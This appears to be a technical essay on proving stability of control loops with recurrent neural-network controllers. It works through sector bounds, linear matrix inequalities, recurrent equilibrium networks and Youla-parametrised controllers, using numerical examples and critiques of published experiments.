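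In setting A the loop stabilises an unstable plant, but only near the target. The controller's action is never larger than 1, while the plant adds 0.2·x to the deviation x at each step. Once x exceeds 5, this growth is larger than the strongest possible correction, so x − 5 grows by at least 20% per step, whatever the memory contains.

The region of attraction is the set of joint starting states from which the loop returns to its target. In setting A its boundary passes through two further resting states of the loop, at x ≈ 4.62 with h ≈ 0.92 and at the mirror image of that point. Both are unstable. Four simulated runs show how the boundary depends on the memory:

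| Starting x | Starting h | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0 | returns to zero |
| 3.8 | 0 | diverges |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | returns to zero |
| 3.6 | −0.5 | diverges |

When the controller's memory is empty, the limit for recovery is x ≈ 3.70. The plant can still recover from x = 4.5 if the memory already holds a strong correction, but it does not recover from x = 3.6 if the memory holds a correction in the wrong direction. An operating limit on x alone is therefore safe only if it holds for every memory state the controller might have.

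Simulation can trace such a boundary in two dimensions, but not in forty. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding stability exactly is NP-hard in general, even for a network with one neuron, so no known algorithm solves all cases in reasonable time. Engineers instead use tests that guarantee stability when passed, but a loop that fails such a test may still be stable.

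### Gain and the small-gain theorem

The simplest of these tests needs only one number for each part of the loop, its gain. The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a whole run. The gain of a system is the smallest number γ such that, when the system starts from rest, the size of its output is never more than γ times the size of its input.

Suppose a disturbance d adds to the controller's action, and call the gains of plant and controller γ₁ and γ₂. Then

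‖x‖ ≤ γ₁·(‖h‖ + ‖d‖)  and  ‖h‖ ≤ γ₂·‖x‖

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

‖x‖ ≤ γ₁·‖d‖ / (1 − γ₁·γ₂)

provided that γ₁·γ₂ < 1. This is the small-gain theorem: if the product of the gains is below 1, each trip around the loop shrinks the signal and the loop as a whole has a finite gain.

In setting C, a constant push of 0.1 eventually moves the plant by 1, so the plant's gain is 10. The controller satisfies |h⁺| ≤ 0.5·|h| + 0.2·|x|, which gives it a gain of 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The product of the two gains is 4, well above the test's limit of 1, so the test fails although the loop is stable. The test does not apply to settings A and B because the plant in A and the controller in B have no finite gain.

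The test fails in setting C because gains carry no sign, so the result is the same if the controller pushes in the wrong direction. With x⁺ = 0.9·x + h instead of 0.9·x − h, the loop is unstable, and deviations grow by 19% per step. The test has to reject this unstable loop, so it also rejects the original one.

### Sector bounds and the circle criterion

A better test keeps the exact equations of everything linear and approximates only the activation function. In the one-unit loop, let v = b·x + w·h be the input of the tanh and s = tanh(v) its output. The graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line of slope 1, so

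s·(v − s) ≥ 0

for every v. This is a sector bound, and tanh lies in the sector [0, 1].

The rest of the loop, from s back to v, is linear. For an oscillation of a given frequency, its effect is multiplication by the complex number

G(z) = (w·z − a·w − b) / (z·(z − a))

where z is the point on the unit circle that corresponds to the frequency, with z = 1 for a constant signal. The real part of G is the share of the signal that comes back in phase. By the circle criterion, the loop is globally stable if the linear part is stable and the real part of G is below 1 everywhere on the unit circle. Intuitively, a tanh that never amplifies cannot sustain a signal of which less than 100% returns in phase.

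In setting C this gives G(z) = (0.5z − 0.65)/(z(z − 0.9)), whose largest real part is about 0.66, so the loop passes easily. The plant's slow, strong response, which gave it a gain of 10, enters G with a negative sign, and G is −1.5 at z = 1.

Setting B also passes, with a largest real part of about 0.93. The controller alone would have G(z) = w/z, which is 1.1 at z = 1 and fails, as expected. The plant's response subtracts 0.4 at the same point, leaving 0.7. The proof covers every initial state, so setting B is globally stable even though its controller fails the δISS test.

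Setting A is excluded because its linear part contains the unstable plant. The sector [0, 1] includes a controller whose output is always zero. The plant diverges without control, so no stability proof can cover that controller.

### From a tanh network to a linear matrix inequality

A network with many neurons has many sector bounds, so there is no single curve to inspect. The usual method is to search for a Lyapunov function, a measure of the joint state that falls at every step. The search is short enough to write out for the one-unit loop.

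First, separate the tanh from the linear equations:

x⁺ = a·x − h,  h⁺ = s,  v = b·x + w·h

Second, forget that s = tanh(v) and keep only the sector bound. Third, propose a quadratic measure with two unknown numbers q and r:

V = x² + 2q·x·h + r·h²

Fourth, look for a positive multiplier τ such that

V⁺ − V + 2τ·s·(v − s) < 0

for all x, h and s except all zero. The added term is never negative in the real loop, so V has to fall. This device for using a known inequality inside a proof is called the S-procedure.

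Finally, collect the terms. The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in x, h and s, and it is negative exactly when the matrix with rows

(1 − a²,  a + q,  −a·q − τ·b)

(a + q,  r − 1,  q − τ·w)

(−a·q − τ·b,  q − τ·w,  2τ − r)

has only positive eigenvalues. Every entry is linear in the unknowns q, r and τ, so this is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and a solver can find a solution or establish that there is none. V itself must also be positive, which requires r > q².

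For setting C, q = −0.7, r = 3.5 and τ = 3 give a matrix with rows (0.19, 0.2, 0.03), (0.2, 2.5, −2.2) and (0.03, −2.2, 2.5). Its three leading determinants are 0.19, 0.435 and 0.139, all positive, so the loop is stable from every starting state. For example, starting from x = 1 and h = 0, V falls from 1 to 0.70 in one step. For setting B, q = 1.3, r = 5.5 and τ = 5 meet the same condition. In a larger loop, V has a matrix P of unknowns and each neuron has its own multiplier, but the steps are the same.

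In setting A the first entry of the matrix is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 whatever the solver tries, so there is no solution. The remedy is a local sector. As long as v stays between −1.18 and 1.18, the graph of tanh lies between the lines of slope 0.7 and 1, and the stronger inequality

(s − 0.7·v)·(v − s) ≥ 0

holds. With it the search succeeds, for example with q = −1.4, r = 3.6 and τ = 12. The proof is valid only where v respects its limits, so we need a set that the loop cannot leave and in which v does so. The ellipse

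x² − 2.8·x·h + 3.6·h² ≤ 2.76

is such a set, because V falls everywhere inside it. It lies in the region of attraction. With an empty memory it certifies all starts up to x = 1.66, less than half the true limit of 3.70. Another choice of slope and V might certify more, but the slope can't go below 0.57, because the loop with a straight line of that slope in place of the tanh is only just stable.

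Detailleur and colleagues address this gap between the certified and the true region. They describe networks by polynomial inequalities and admit a richer class of Lyapunov functions than earlier versions of the method. Their solver enlarges the certified region directly, whereas earlier procedures did so indirectly. Since no polynomial equation describes tanh exactly, they also propose a similarly shaped activation function that has an exact description. This removes the slack from the sector bound, but only for networks that use the new function. They also extend the method from memoryless networks to a broad class of recurrent ones.

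### Integral quadratic constraints

A sector bound constrains one time step. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) can relate several. Tanh also has a slope between 0 and 1 everywhere, so the changes from one step to the next, Δv and Δs, satisfy

Δs·(Δv − Δs) ≥ 0

Using this requires the previous values of v and s, so the analysis adds a small linear filter to the loop to store them. In general, an IQC consists of such a filter and a matrix M. The filter turns the component's inputs and outputs into a signal r, and the sum of rᵀMr over the run must never be negative. Individual terms can be negative, which allows IQCs to describe components that store energy and release it later.

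An IQC can also replace a part of the plant that the engineer knows only roughly. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) treat an inverted pendulum this way in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*. They keep the linearised pendulum exact and put the remainder, θ − sin θ, in the sector [0, 0.41] for angles θ up to 1.4 radians. The resulting proof covers every remainder in that sector, but it holds only for angles up to 1.4 radians, even though the general theorem is stated for all starting states.

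### Training a recurrent controller inside the stable set

So far the weights were fixed. Reinforcement learning changes them continually and by itself guarantees nothing about the loop: in their overview of learning methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of the model-free kind as "none intrinsic". Gu and colleagues restrict the training so that every controller it tries has a proof of stability. Their controllers have the form

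h⁺ = A·h + B₁·s + B₂·y

u = C₁·h + D₁·s + D₂·y

s = tanh(C₂·h + D₃·y)

and the plant reveals only some of its states in the measurement y.

They first rewrite each tanh as half its input plus half a remainder, s = (v + e)/2, where |e| ≤ |v|. The joint state ζ of plant and memory then follows a linear update with e as an input. If an LMI of the kind above holds with a decay rate ρ, then

‖x(k)‖ ≤ √(cond P)·ρᵏ·‖x(0)‖

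where cond P is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. The statement assumes that the memory starts at zero. A controller that takes over with something already in its memory is covered too, because the proof bounds the whole joint state. The starting memory then simply counts as part of the starting deviation.

The difficulty is that the weights are now unknowns as well. They multiply the entries of P, and the condition stops being linear. Gu and colleagues rearrange it in terms of the inverse Q of P and then replace the remaining curved term by a tangent. For a single number the replacement is

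1/Q ≥ 2·P̄ − P̄²·Q

where P̄ is the value of P from the previous round. The right-hand side is a straight line that touches the curve 1/Q at Q = 1/P̄ and lies below it elsewhere. Any weights that satisfy the straightened condition therefore satisfy the original one. The condition loses some stable controllers, mostly those far from the present one.

Training alternates two steps. A policy gradient step, the standard way to improve a controller from the rewards of trial runs, moves the weights towards higher reward and may take them outside the certified set. A projection step then finds the nearest weights that satisfy the LMI, recomputes P, and moves the tangent to the new point. The previous solution always satisfies the new condition, so the projection always has a feasible solution. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of units, and the solver's time grows with roughly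 the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the network makes the projection about 64 times slower, though only during training.

They compared policy gradient with projection to plain policy gradient on six simulated tasks: a linear and a nonlinear inverted pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-link pendubot, car steering and frequency control of a 39-bus power grid. In every task except the power grid, the networks had 16 memory entries and 16 tanh units. With projection, the reward was high after the first few projection steps, and the sample runs converged in every task. Without it, some runs diverged in every task except car steering, where the plant is stable by itself.

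The guarantee holds, but three features of the study limit the comparison. First, the projected method uses the plant's equations and a starting P from a classical linear design, while plain policy gradient has neither. In three of the tasks the projected method reached its best performance in a single step, which suggests that the classical design accounts for much of its performance. Second, five of the six plants are linear. Third, the rate was ρ = 1 for both pendulums, so the bound keeps the state within a fixed multiple of its initial size but does not guarantee that it returns to zero. The cart-pole, pendubot and car used ρ = 0.98, which halves the bound every 34 steps.

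The sector bound also restricts the controller. Because the sector includes s = 0, the controller's linear part, given by A, B₂, C₁ and D₂, must stabilise the plant on its own. The tanh units can improve the reward, but the proof never relies on them for stability. The one-unit controller has no such linear part, which is why setting A fails. The guarantee also assumes that the action u can grow without limit. Real actuators saturate, and an unstable plant then has a bounded region of attraction, as in setting A.

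### Virtual sensors in the loop

A virtual sensor adds a third state to the loop, alongside those of the plant and the controller. In *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, Hilgert and Schwung (2025) study a linear plant and a proportional-integral controller with limited output, where a gated recurrent network estimates one of the measurements. They combine the plant, controller and network into one linear system with scalar nonlinearities (the tanh units and the controller's limits) and look for a Lyapunov function.

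A Lur'e–Postnikov Lyapunov function has more freedom than a quadratic one because it adds, for each nonlinearity, a multiple of the area under its graph, ∫tanh(σ)dσ from 0 to v. The added terms use the actual shape of the activation function, which a sector bound discards, so the function can prove stability for loops that fail the circle criterion.

A standard GRU does not fit this scheme, because its gates multiply signals. The area under a graph is well defined for a function of one number, but for a product of two signals the corresponding integral depends on the path. For example, integrating the pair (m·n, 0) from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives 0 if m is raised first and 0.5 if n is raised first, so no single energy function can match both.

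Hilgert and Schwung therefore change the cell. The update gate becomes a trained constant α, and the reset gate f enters by addition:

h⁺ = (1 − σ(α))∘tanh(W·v + G·f + U·h + b) + σ(α)∘h

Here v is the input of the sensor network, and G is an extra weight matrix. Every nonlinearity now acts on one number, so the LMI applies. In the reported tests, the new cell predicts as accurately as GRUs and LSTMs on a NASA data set of jet engine wear. A linearised boiler serves as the example for the stability proof.

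The cell can no longer adjust how long it retains information based on the input, which is the purpose of an update gate. The benchmark is a weak test of that loss because its windows are only 30 time steps long. The argument about areas also does not show that stability is impossible to prove for loops with standard GRUs. If a gate value g between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal c, the product p = gc satisfies p·(c − p) ≥ 0, which is again a sector bound. A quadratic Lyapunov function can use that bound, with a ceiling on the gate as in the tests for isolated networks. The resulting test would be more conservative, but the engineer could keep the original cell.

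### Predictive control with a learned model

In model predictive control, the controller is an optimiser that uses the network as its model of the plant. The optimiser has no simple formula that a sector could bound, so the classical stability proof instead uses the cost of the best plan as the Lyapunov function. Suppose the best plan now costs 10 and its first step accounts for 2. At the next step the controller can reuse the rest of the plan, which costs 8. If it can extend that plan at no extra cost, the new best plan costs at most 8. The cost keeps falling in this way until the plant reaches its target.

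The argument relies on the assumptions that the plant behaves as the model predicts and that the controller has access to the model's state. With a learned recurrent model, these assumptions need additional premises: the model is δISS, the mismatch between model and plant is bounded, and the observer converges to the correct hidden state.

The δISS premise is the easiest to check, because it follows from the weights. However, it limits the proof to plants that settle by themselves. Without control, a deviation in the plant of setting A grows by a factor of 6.2 in ten steps, but a δISS model must predict that the deviation eventually disappears. For example, a model that keeps 99% of the deviation per step predicts a factor of 0.90 after ten steps.

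The mismatch premise is much harder to verify, because it concerns the worst error over all states and actions the loop may visit, and a test set gives only the errors at the points it contains. Schoellig and colleagues list error bounds based on regularity, such as a limit on how fast the error changes, as one option for neural network models. Suppose the error changes by at most 5 per unit of change in any of six inputs, and each input ranges over an interval of length 2. On a grid with spacing 0.1, a point can be 0.05 from the nearest test point in all six inputs at once, so its error can differ from the tested one by up to 6·5·0.05 = 1.5. Even this grid needs 64 million tests.

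The form of the bound on the model error matters as well as its size. Suppose that with a perfect model the controller would shrink the deviation from the target to 80% of its value at each step. If the model error adds up to 0.05 at each step, the deviation is guaranteed to fall only to 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25. If the error is instead at most 5% of the current deviation, the deviation still shrinks to at most 85% of its value at each step, so the plant converges to its target. If the error can reach 25% of the current deviation, that limit rises to 105% and the proof of convergence fails.

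If a model has the δISS property, a copy of it can serve as an observer, because the copy's state converges to the model's. The gap between the model and the plant remains, however, and convergence takes time. In a comparison by Cevaal and colleagues, an LSTM-based controller tracked a reference poorly at the start of each noisy run, probably because its hidden state had not yet converged. Afterwards it tracked better than the Mamba-based controller.

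The proof also assumes that the optimiser finishes in time. In the same study, the LSTM-based controller took an average of 0.20 seconds per decision on a simulated Van der Pol oscillator, a plant that oscillates by itself, but only 0.10 seconds were available. The proof therefore does not cover such a loop on real hardware.

Internal model control avoids the optimiser. In *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems*, Bonassi and Scattolini (2021) train one GRU as a model of the plant and a second, the controller, as an approximate inverse of that model. Both networks satisfy the δISS condition, and the plant is assumed to be stable. The controller receives the reference and the mismatch between the plant's output and the model's. If the model is perfect and starts in the right state, the mismatch is zero and there is no feedback. The controller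 and the plant then form a chain of two stable systems, which is itself stable. If the model is imperfect, the loop closes only through the mismatch, and the small-gain theorem guarantees stability when the gain of the controller times the gain of the mismatch is below 1.

This is the only arrangement in which stability of the parts comes close to guaranteeing stability of the whole, which is why δISS networks attract interest. Bonassi and Scattolini tested it on a simulated four-tank system and report performance similar to that of predictive control with much less computation. The plant must again be stable without control.

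### What is missing for Mamba

Cevaal and colleagues do not prove that their Mamba-based predictive controller is stable, but they describe a possible way to prove it. They cite a 2026 result by Bold, Schimperna and others that establishes exponential stability for predictive control with general input-output models. The result requires the plant and model to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change at most in proportion to changes in their inputs, and the prediction error to satisfy a proportional bound.

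For the Lipschitz premise they go through the network part by part. Its activation functions satisfy the condition everywhere, and the exponential in the step-size rule satisfies it on any bounded range. The recurrent part keeps its state bounded if the matrix A is stable. Mamba also multiplies two internal signals, f and g, and here the constants combine as

L = M_f·L_g + M_g·L_f

where M is the largest value of each signal and L its Lipschitz constant. The product is therefore Lipschitz only if both signals are bounded, which has to follow from limits on the plant's state and the control action.

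This shows that a constant exists on a bounded set, but not that it is small enough to be useful. The layers' constants multiply, so if each of the six layers in the model for the Van der Pol oscillator at most doubled a difference, the bound would be 64. The normalisation layers, which the analysis does not cover, can be steeper. They divide a signal by its own size, with a small safeguard ε that keeps the divisor from reaching zero, so their slope near zero is about 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common choice ε = 0.00001.

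The proportional error bound is missing altogether, and ordinary training won't produce it. The bound requires zero error at the target, so a model that predicts a deviation of 0.01 when the plant is at rest there violates it, however accurate the model is elsewhere. A controller that follows a changing reference needs a model with zero error at every resting point it visits.

Cevaal and colleagues reset the hidden state to zero at every control step and supply the measured plant state as an input, so their controller needs no observer. They suspect that this also makes the controller more sensitive to measurement noise. Carrying the hidden state over between steps gave similar results in a single noiseless comparison, but the stability analysis would then have to assume that an observer converges.

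The remaining evidence is experimental. The controller stabilised the oscillator from all 100 randomly drawn starting points, though one run had larger oscillations before it settled. On the laboratory rig, each decision took 0.038 seconds on average and the limit was 0.040 seconds, so a decision that took only 6% longer than average would have come too late.

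## Networks built to satisfy a stability bound for every choice of weights

Gu and colleagues keep a controller stable during training by solving an LMI after every gradient step, which becomes slow for large networks. Direct parametrisation avoids solving LMIs during training. The training algorithm adjusts a vector of free parameters θ, and a fixed formula converts any θ into weights that satisfy the LMI. Similarly, writing a single weight as w = e^θ keeps it positive for every real number θ. Training can then use ordinary gradient descent without constraints or penalties, and the stability guarantee holds at every step, whatever the data and the objective.

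### The recurrent equilibrium network

The best-known design of this kind comes from Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*. Apart from constant offsets, a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has the form

h⁺ = A·h + B₁·s + B₂·v

o = C₂·h + D₂·s + D₃·v

s = σ(D₁·s + C₁·h + D₄·v)

where v is the input, o the output and s the vector of neuron outputs. The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1 everywhere, as it does for tanh.

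The vector s appears on both sides of the third line, so the network must solve for s at each time step. The part of the network that does this is called the implicit, or equilibrium, layer. For one neuron with D₁ = 0.5 and a remaining input of 1, the equation s = tanh(0.5·s + 1) has a single solution, s ≈ 0.90. With D₁ = 2 and no other input, s = tanh(2·s) has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.96, so the output is undefined. The REN's stability condition also rules out such cases, since for one neuron it requires D₁ < 1.

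If D₁ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on the neurons before it, so their outputs can be computed in order without solving an equation. This acyclic REN still includes all feedforward networks of any depth as special cases, because the entries of D₁ can pass the output of one layer to the next.

Every REN is contracting. A designer can also require it to satisfy an incremental IQC, which constrains the difference between two runs. The usual choice is a Lipschitz bound γ, which limits the difference between the outputs, measured over the whole run, to at most γ times the difference between the inputs. Another choice is passivity, which is useful for robots that touch their surroundings.

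### From free numbers to stable weights

A REN is contracting if one can find matrices E, P and Λ such that the matrix with rows

(E + Eᵀ − P,  −Cᵀ,  Fᵀ)

(−C,  W,  Bᵀ)

(F,  B,  P)

has only positive eigenvalues. P is symmetric and Λ is diagonal with positive entries. The other letters abbreviate products with the weights: F = E·A, B = E·B₁, C = Λ·C₁ and W = 2Λ − Λ·D₁ − D₁ᵀ·Λ.

The usual approach is to choose the weights and then test the matrix. Revay and colleagues instead let the training algorithm choose any matrix X, set the matrix above equal to XᵀX + εI, and read the weights off its blocks. For any X and any small positive ε, XᵀX + εI has only positive eigenvalues.

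A model with one memory entry and no neurons shows why this works. The matrix shrinks to the rows (2E − P, F) and (F, P), and X has two columns, p and q. Comparing entries gives F = p·q and 2E = |p|² + |q|² + 2ε, so

A = F/E = 2·(p·q) / (|p|² + |q|² + 2ε)

The absolute value of the numerator never exceeds |p|² + |q|², so A always lies strictly between −1 and 1. With p = (1, 0) and q = (2, 1), A is about 0.67. If a large gradient step moves them to p = (10, 4) and q = (−30, 1), A becomes about −0.58 and the model is still stable.

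With one neuron, X has three columns. If they are (1, 0, 1), (−1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1), and ε is negligible, the network is h⁺ = 0.75·h − 0.25·σ(h). Since the slope of σ is between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the distance between two runs by a factor between 0.5 and 0.75. The input and output weights do not affect contraction, so they can take any values. They do matter when a Lipschitz bound is prescribed, and the formula for the matrix then gains terms that contain them.

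X has (2n + q)² entries for n memory entries and q neurons, so its size grows quadratically. In the largest system identification test below, which uses 75 memory entries and 150 neurons, X has 90,000 entries.

### What the REN experiments found

Revay and colleagues compared RENs with a plain recurrent network and an LSTM on measurements from an F-16 fighter, where a shaker vibrated a wing and three accelerometers recorded the response. Each model had about 118,000 parameters and trained for 70 passes through the data. To measure sensitivity, they used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs that changed the output most. The search can miss a pair that changes the output more, so the largest change found is a lower limit on the true gain.

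The REN without a prescribed bound predicted slightly better than the LSTM and had about a tenth of the plain network's sensitivity. On a second benchmark, an electronic circuit with process noise, it had about a hundredth of the plain network's sensitivity. The models in that benchmark had about 42,000 parameters. In one test on the aircraft data, the two conventional networks magnified a small malicious change to the input 980 and 290 times, while two RENs with prescribed bounds magnified it 37 and 8.6 times. The REN needed about as many passes through the data as the LSTM, but this does not show which trains faster, because a pass can take much longer when the model solves an equation at every time step.

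A tighter bound made the acyclic REN less accurate on the aircraft data:

| Prescribed bound | Largest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none | 91.0 | 16.2% |

In the first row, the model's true gain lies between 8.8 and 10, so the bound is nearly exact and looseness in the bound can't explain much of the error. A more probable cause is that the aircraft amplifies some vibrations more than tenfold, which a model with a gain below 10 cannot reproduce. RENs with a full equilibrium layer, which solve an equation at each step, were no more accurate here than acyclic ones (16.8% without a bound).

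### Reacting to surprises

A contracting network does not always stabilise the plant it controls, as the last row of the closed-loop table for the one-unit loop shows. The Youla construction, which control theorists have used for linear systems since the 1970s, adds the network to a base controller that already stabilises the plant. An observer predicts each measurement. The network Q receives only the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, and adds its own action to that of the base controller.

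For a linear plant the reason this works takes one line. The observer contains a model of the plant, receives the same total action and corrects itself with a gain L. Its estimation error e then follows

e⁺ = (A − L·C)·e + w − L·n

where A and C here describe the plant, w is the disturbance and n the sensor noise. The action has cancelled. Whatever Q does, it cannot influence the surprises it will receive, so there is no feedback loop around Q. Disturbances drive the observer error, the error drives Q, and Q drives a loop that the base controller has already stabilised. This is the chain of stable systems from Bonassi and Scattolini's internal model control, extended to unstable plants by the base controller.

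The construction also excludes very little. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, restate a result for linear plants: a controller gives a contracting loop with a Lipschitz bound exactly when one can write it in Youla form with a contracting, Lipschitz Q. Setting B of the one-unit loop is a good test, because its controller, h⁺ = tanh(1.1·h + 0.2·x), does not contract. No REN can have this behaviour when connected directly. In Youla form the plant needs no base controller, the observer is a copy of the plant, and Q is

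x̂⁺ = 0.5·x̂ − h,  h⁺ = tanh(1.1·h + 0.2·(x̂ + surprise))

with output −h. This Q is the whole loop of setting B with the surprise as an input. That loop does contract, because the Lyapunov proof given for it also applies to the difference between two runs.

For nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements, the action no longer cancels from the observer error. Barbara and colleagues give a counterexample with a plant that halves the absolute value of its state:

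x⁺ = 0.5·|x| + u + w

The observer uses the same equation without w, and Q applies u = 2.5 − 5·(surprise) when that value is negative and zero otherwise. Although all the parts are stable, the loop's long-run behavior under a constant disturbance w = 2 depends on where it starts. A run that starts with the plant at 0 and the observer at −1 settles at x ≈ −1.44, while a run that starts with the plant at −1 and the observer at 0 oscillates indefinitely between about −9.3 and 6.3.

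They prove a weaker property instead, which they call d-tube contraction. Runs converge to a tube around the undisturbed trajectory, and the tube's width is proportional to the largest disturbance. In the example, the surprise can't exceed 4 in the long run, because each step leaves it at no more than half its previous value plus 2. The state also stays bounded, but a bound proportional to the disturbance can still be wide.

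### The Youla-REN in training

Barbara and colleagues use a REN for Q and call the result a Youla-REN. They tested it on three simulated problems, chosen because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce unstable controllers for them.

In the simplest of these, the objective penalised only control effort. Applying no control minimises this objective but leaves the plant unstable. The Youla-REN reduced the objective well below the base controller's value and the loop remained stable, although the objective contained no stability term.

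Another problem was a linear plant whose optimal controller lies very close to the edge of instability. Here the Youla-REN was compared with a "residual" controller, in which the same kind of network receives the raw measurements and adds its action to the base controller's. Over ten random seeds, the Youla-REN converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost, and the residual version never came close. Some residual controllers looked stable over the 100 seconds used in training but diverged when the simulation ran longer. A longer test would have caught these failures, but it is hard to know in advance how long the test needs to be.

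On a linearised cart-pole with an unknown pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, the Youla-REN was stable over the whole range and performed nearly as well as a classical controller that was given the mass. A residual LSTM became unstable when the pole was light. An LSTM without a base controller sometimes reached a similar cost, but it needed many more training steps, and its cost spiked frequently when training produced unstable controllers. Barbara and colleagues say that more tuning might produce a stable LSTM controller.

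Because the mass varies, the surprise again depends on the action, so Q needs a gain limit. The published settings of the filters and bounds imply that this limit lets the Youla-REN react about 230 times as strongly to its input as a residual REN with the same kind of guarantee. The small-gain theorem permits the stronger reaction because the action influences the surprise far less than it influences the raw measurement. In the experiments, switching from the guaranteed Youla form to the guaranteed residual form caused an extreme loss of performance.

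### Faster layers with a prescribed gain

Barbara and colleagues note that solving a REN's equilibrium layer can be slow in large models, and that the formula for the weights makes sparse structures such as convolutions hard to include. The robust recurrent deep network (R2DN), a 2025 design, replaces the equilibrium layer with an ordinary deep network whose output never changes by more than its input does. The formula for the weights keeps the gain of the linear part, measured from the deep network's output back to its input, below 1. Contraction then follows from the small-gain theorem, and each time step takes a single pass through the deep network. Because the proof describes the whole deep network with only one number, it may exclude models that a more detailed proof would accept.

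State-space layers are another way to make these networks fast. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) stacks layers that each consist of a linear system and a static nonlinearity, with a direct path around both. If the linear system has gain γ and the nonlinearity has Lipschitz constant ζ, the layer's gain is at most γ·ζ + 1, so three layers with γ = ζ = 1 amplify a signal at most eightfold. The final output matrix is scaled so that the whole network meets the prescribed bound, which means the gains of individual layers can vary freely during training.

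The paper gives two formulas for the linear systems. The complete one can represent almost every linear system within the bound that has equal numbers of inputs, states and outputs, but its state matrix is dense, so a computer has to simulate it step by step. The diagonal one allows parallel computation over a whole sequence, but cannot represent some systems that satisfy the bound. In a test with a linear target of gain 3, the complete formula reached that gain once the prescribed bound was somewhat looser than 3, while the diagonal one stayed well below 3 even with generous bounds.

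The same trade-off appeared in full networks trained on measurements from two cascaded water tanks. With 1,358 parameters, the network with the complete formula had a test error of 0.316 and took 83 seconds to train. With 1,385 parameters, the diagonal version had an error of 0.430 and took 13 seconds. The benchmark has a single test run, and the errors varied between repetitions by 0.054 and 0.140 respectively. The overall gain was also trainable in this test, so the results don't show how much performance is lost by fixing the bound. Massai and colleagues add that the diagonal version's speed advantage can disappear in control, because a nonlinear plant has to be simulated step by step.

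In *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) use the diagonal version to control four simulated wheeled robots that must reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. The plant's reported gain is 18.573, and the researchers keep the gain of the three-layer controller just below 1/18.573, or about 0.054, so the small-gain theorem applies at every training step. The robots reached their goals without a collision.

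### Stability only near a target

Like any δISS model, these networks cannot represent the ball on a track with two hollows. Locally stable neural differential equations restrict the guarantee to a region around one resting state and learn that region together with the model.

One way to construct such a model uses two networks. The first proposes a rate of change f for the state h. The second is a Lyapunov function V that is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere. Wherever V ≤ 1, the model replaces f with

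f − ∇V·max(∇V·f + α·V, 0) / |∇V|²

where ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. The correction is zero if V already falls at the relative rate α, and otherwise removes just enough of f to make it fall that fast. No run can leave the region V ≤ 1, and all runs inside it converge. Outside, the model is free to have other resting states.

An example for the ball is dh/dt = h − h³, which has stable resting states at 1 and −1. With V = (h − 1)²/0.81 and α = 0.2, no correction is necessary, and the certified region runs from 0.1 to 1.9. The true region of attraction of the resting state at 1 is every positive h.

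The certificate covers the differential equation but not the solver's steps. If a simple solver updates the state by adding the rate of change times a step Δt, the resting state at 1 becomes unstable once Δt exceeds 1. Zakwan and colleagues raise the same objection to continuous-time controllers, because discretising them does not always preserve the gain.

### From certified weights to a safe controller

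Even if every weight vector is certified, several further premises are needed to conclude that the trained controller is safe, and the formula for the weights establishes only the first of them.

**Every choice of free parameters meets the bound.** This is a theorem, and I know of no reason to doubt it for the networks above in exact arithmetic.

Rounding and numerical approximations can matter when a network is close to the bound, though. The complete L2RU formula divides by the norm of a matrix, and overestimating that norm keeps the bound valid. Power iteration, a common fast way to estimate the norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early can produce a network that slightly violates the bound.

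**The plant behaves as the model predicts.** Suppose the model is x⁺ = 0.8·x + u, the observer is a copy of it, and Q sets u to −q times the surprise. If the model is exact, the loop is stable for every q. If the real plant keeps 90% of its deviation per step, the loop is unstable for q above 2.8. If it keeps only 70%, the limit falls to 0.6, even though this plant is more stable than the model. As in internal model control, the mismatch creates a feedback loop, here around Q.

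Barbara and colleagues answer this objection with the gain limit they used for the cart-pole. In the example, the gain from the added action to the surprise is at most 5 for any plant that keeps between 70% and 90%, so every q below 0.2 is safe. This limit on q is a third of what the plants actually allow, and the engineer has to know the 70% to 90% range to calculate it. Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that gains estimated from a finite set of simulations are lower limits, which are not enough for a certificate. Their own example shows how easily the premise of a finite gain can fail. In the robot equations as printed, position is the running sum of velocity, so a robot that drives one metre and stops remains a metre away forever. The total size of its position signal therefore grows without limit, and the plant has no finite gain. Either the value 18.573 belongs to another version of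 the plant, or the certificate does not hold.

**The method assumes that the base controller and the observer work correctly.** An unstable plant needs a stabilising controller before the Youla construction can start, so the method can only improve an existing solution. The guarantee also holds only where the base controller's own guarantee holds. In setting A, for example, no choice of Q can stabilise a run that starts beyond x = 5.

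The observer has to reproduce the undisturbed plant exactly. Revay and colleagues trained a REN with 51 memory entries and 200 neurons to act as an observer for a simulated combustion-like process with a single sensor. Its estimate converged quickly from a wrong start, whereas a plain simulation from the same start never did. But a learned observer is only approximately correct. With a one-step error of at most ρ and a contraction rate α, their limit on the lasting estimation error is 2ρ/(1 − α), times a factor that depends on the Lyapunov function. For ρ = 0.01, α = 0.95 and a factor of 2, the estimate can stay wrong by up to 0.8. Barbara and colleagues describe the need for a good observer as the drawback of their method, and leave observers for complex real systems to future work.

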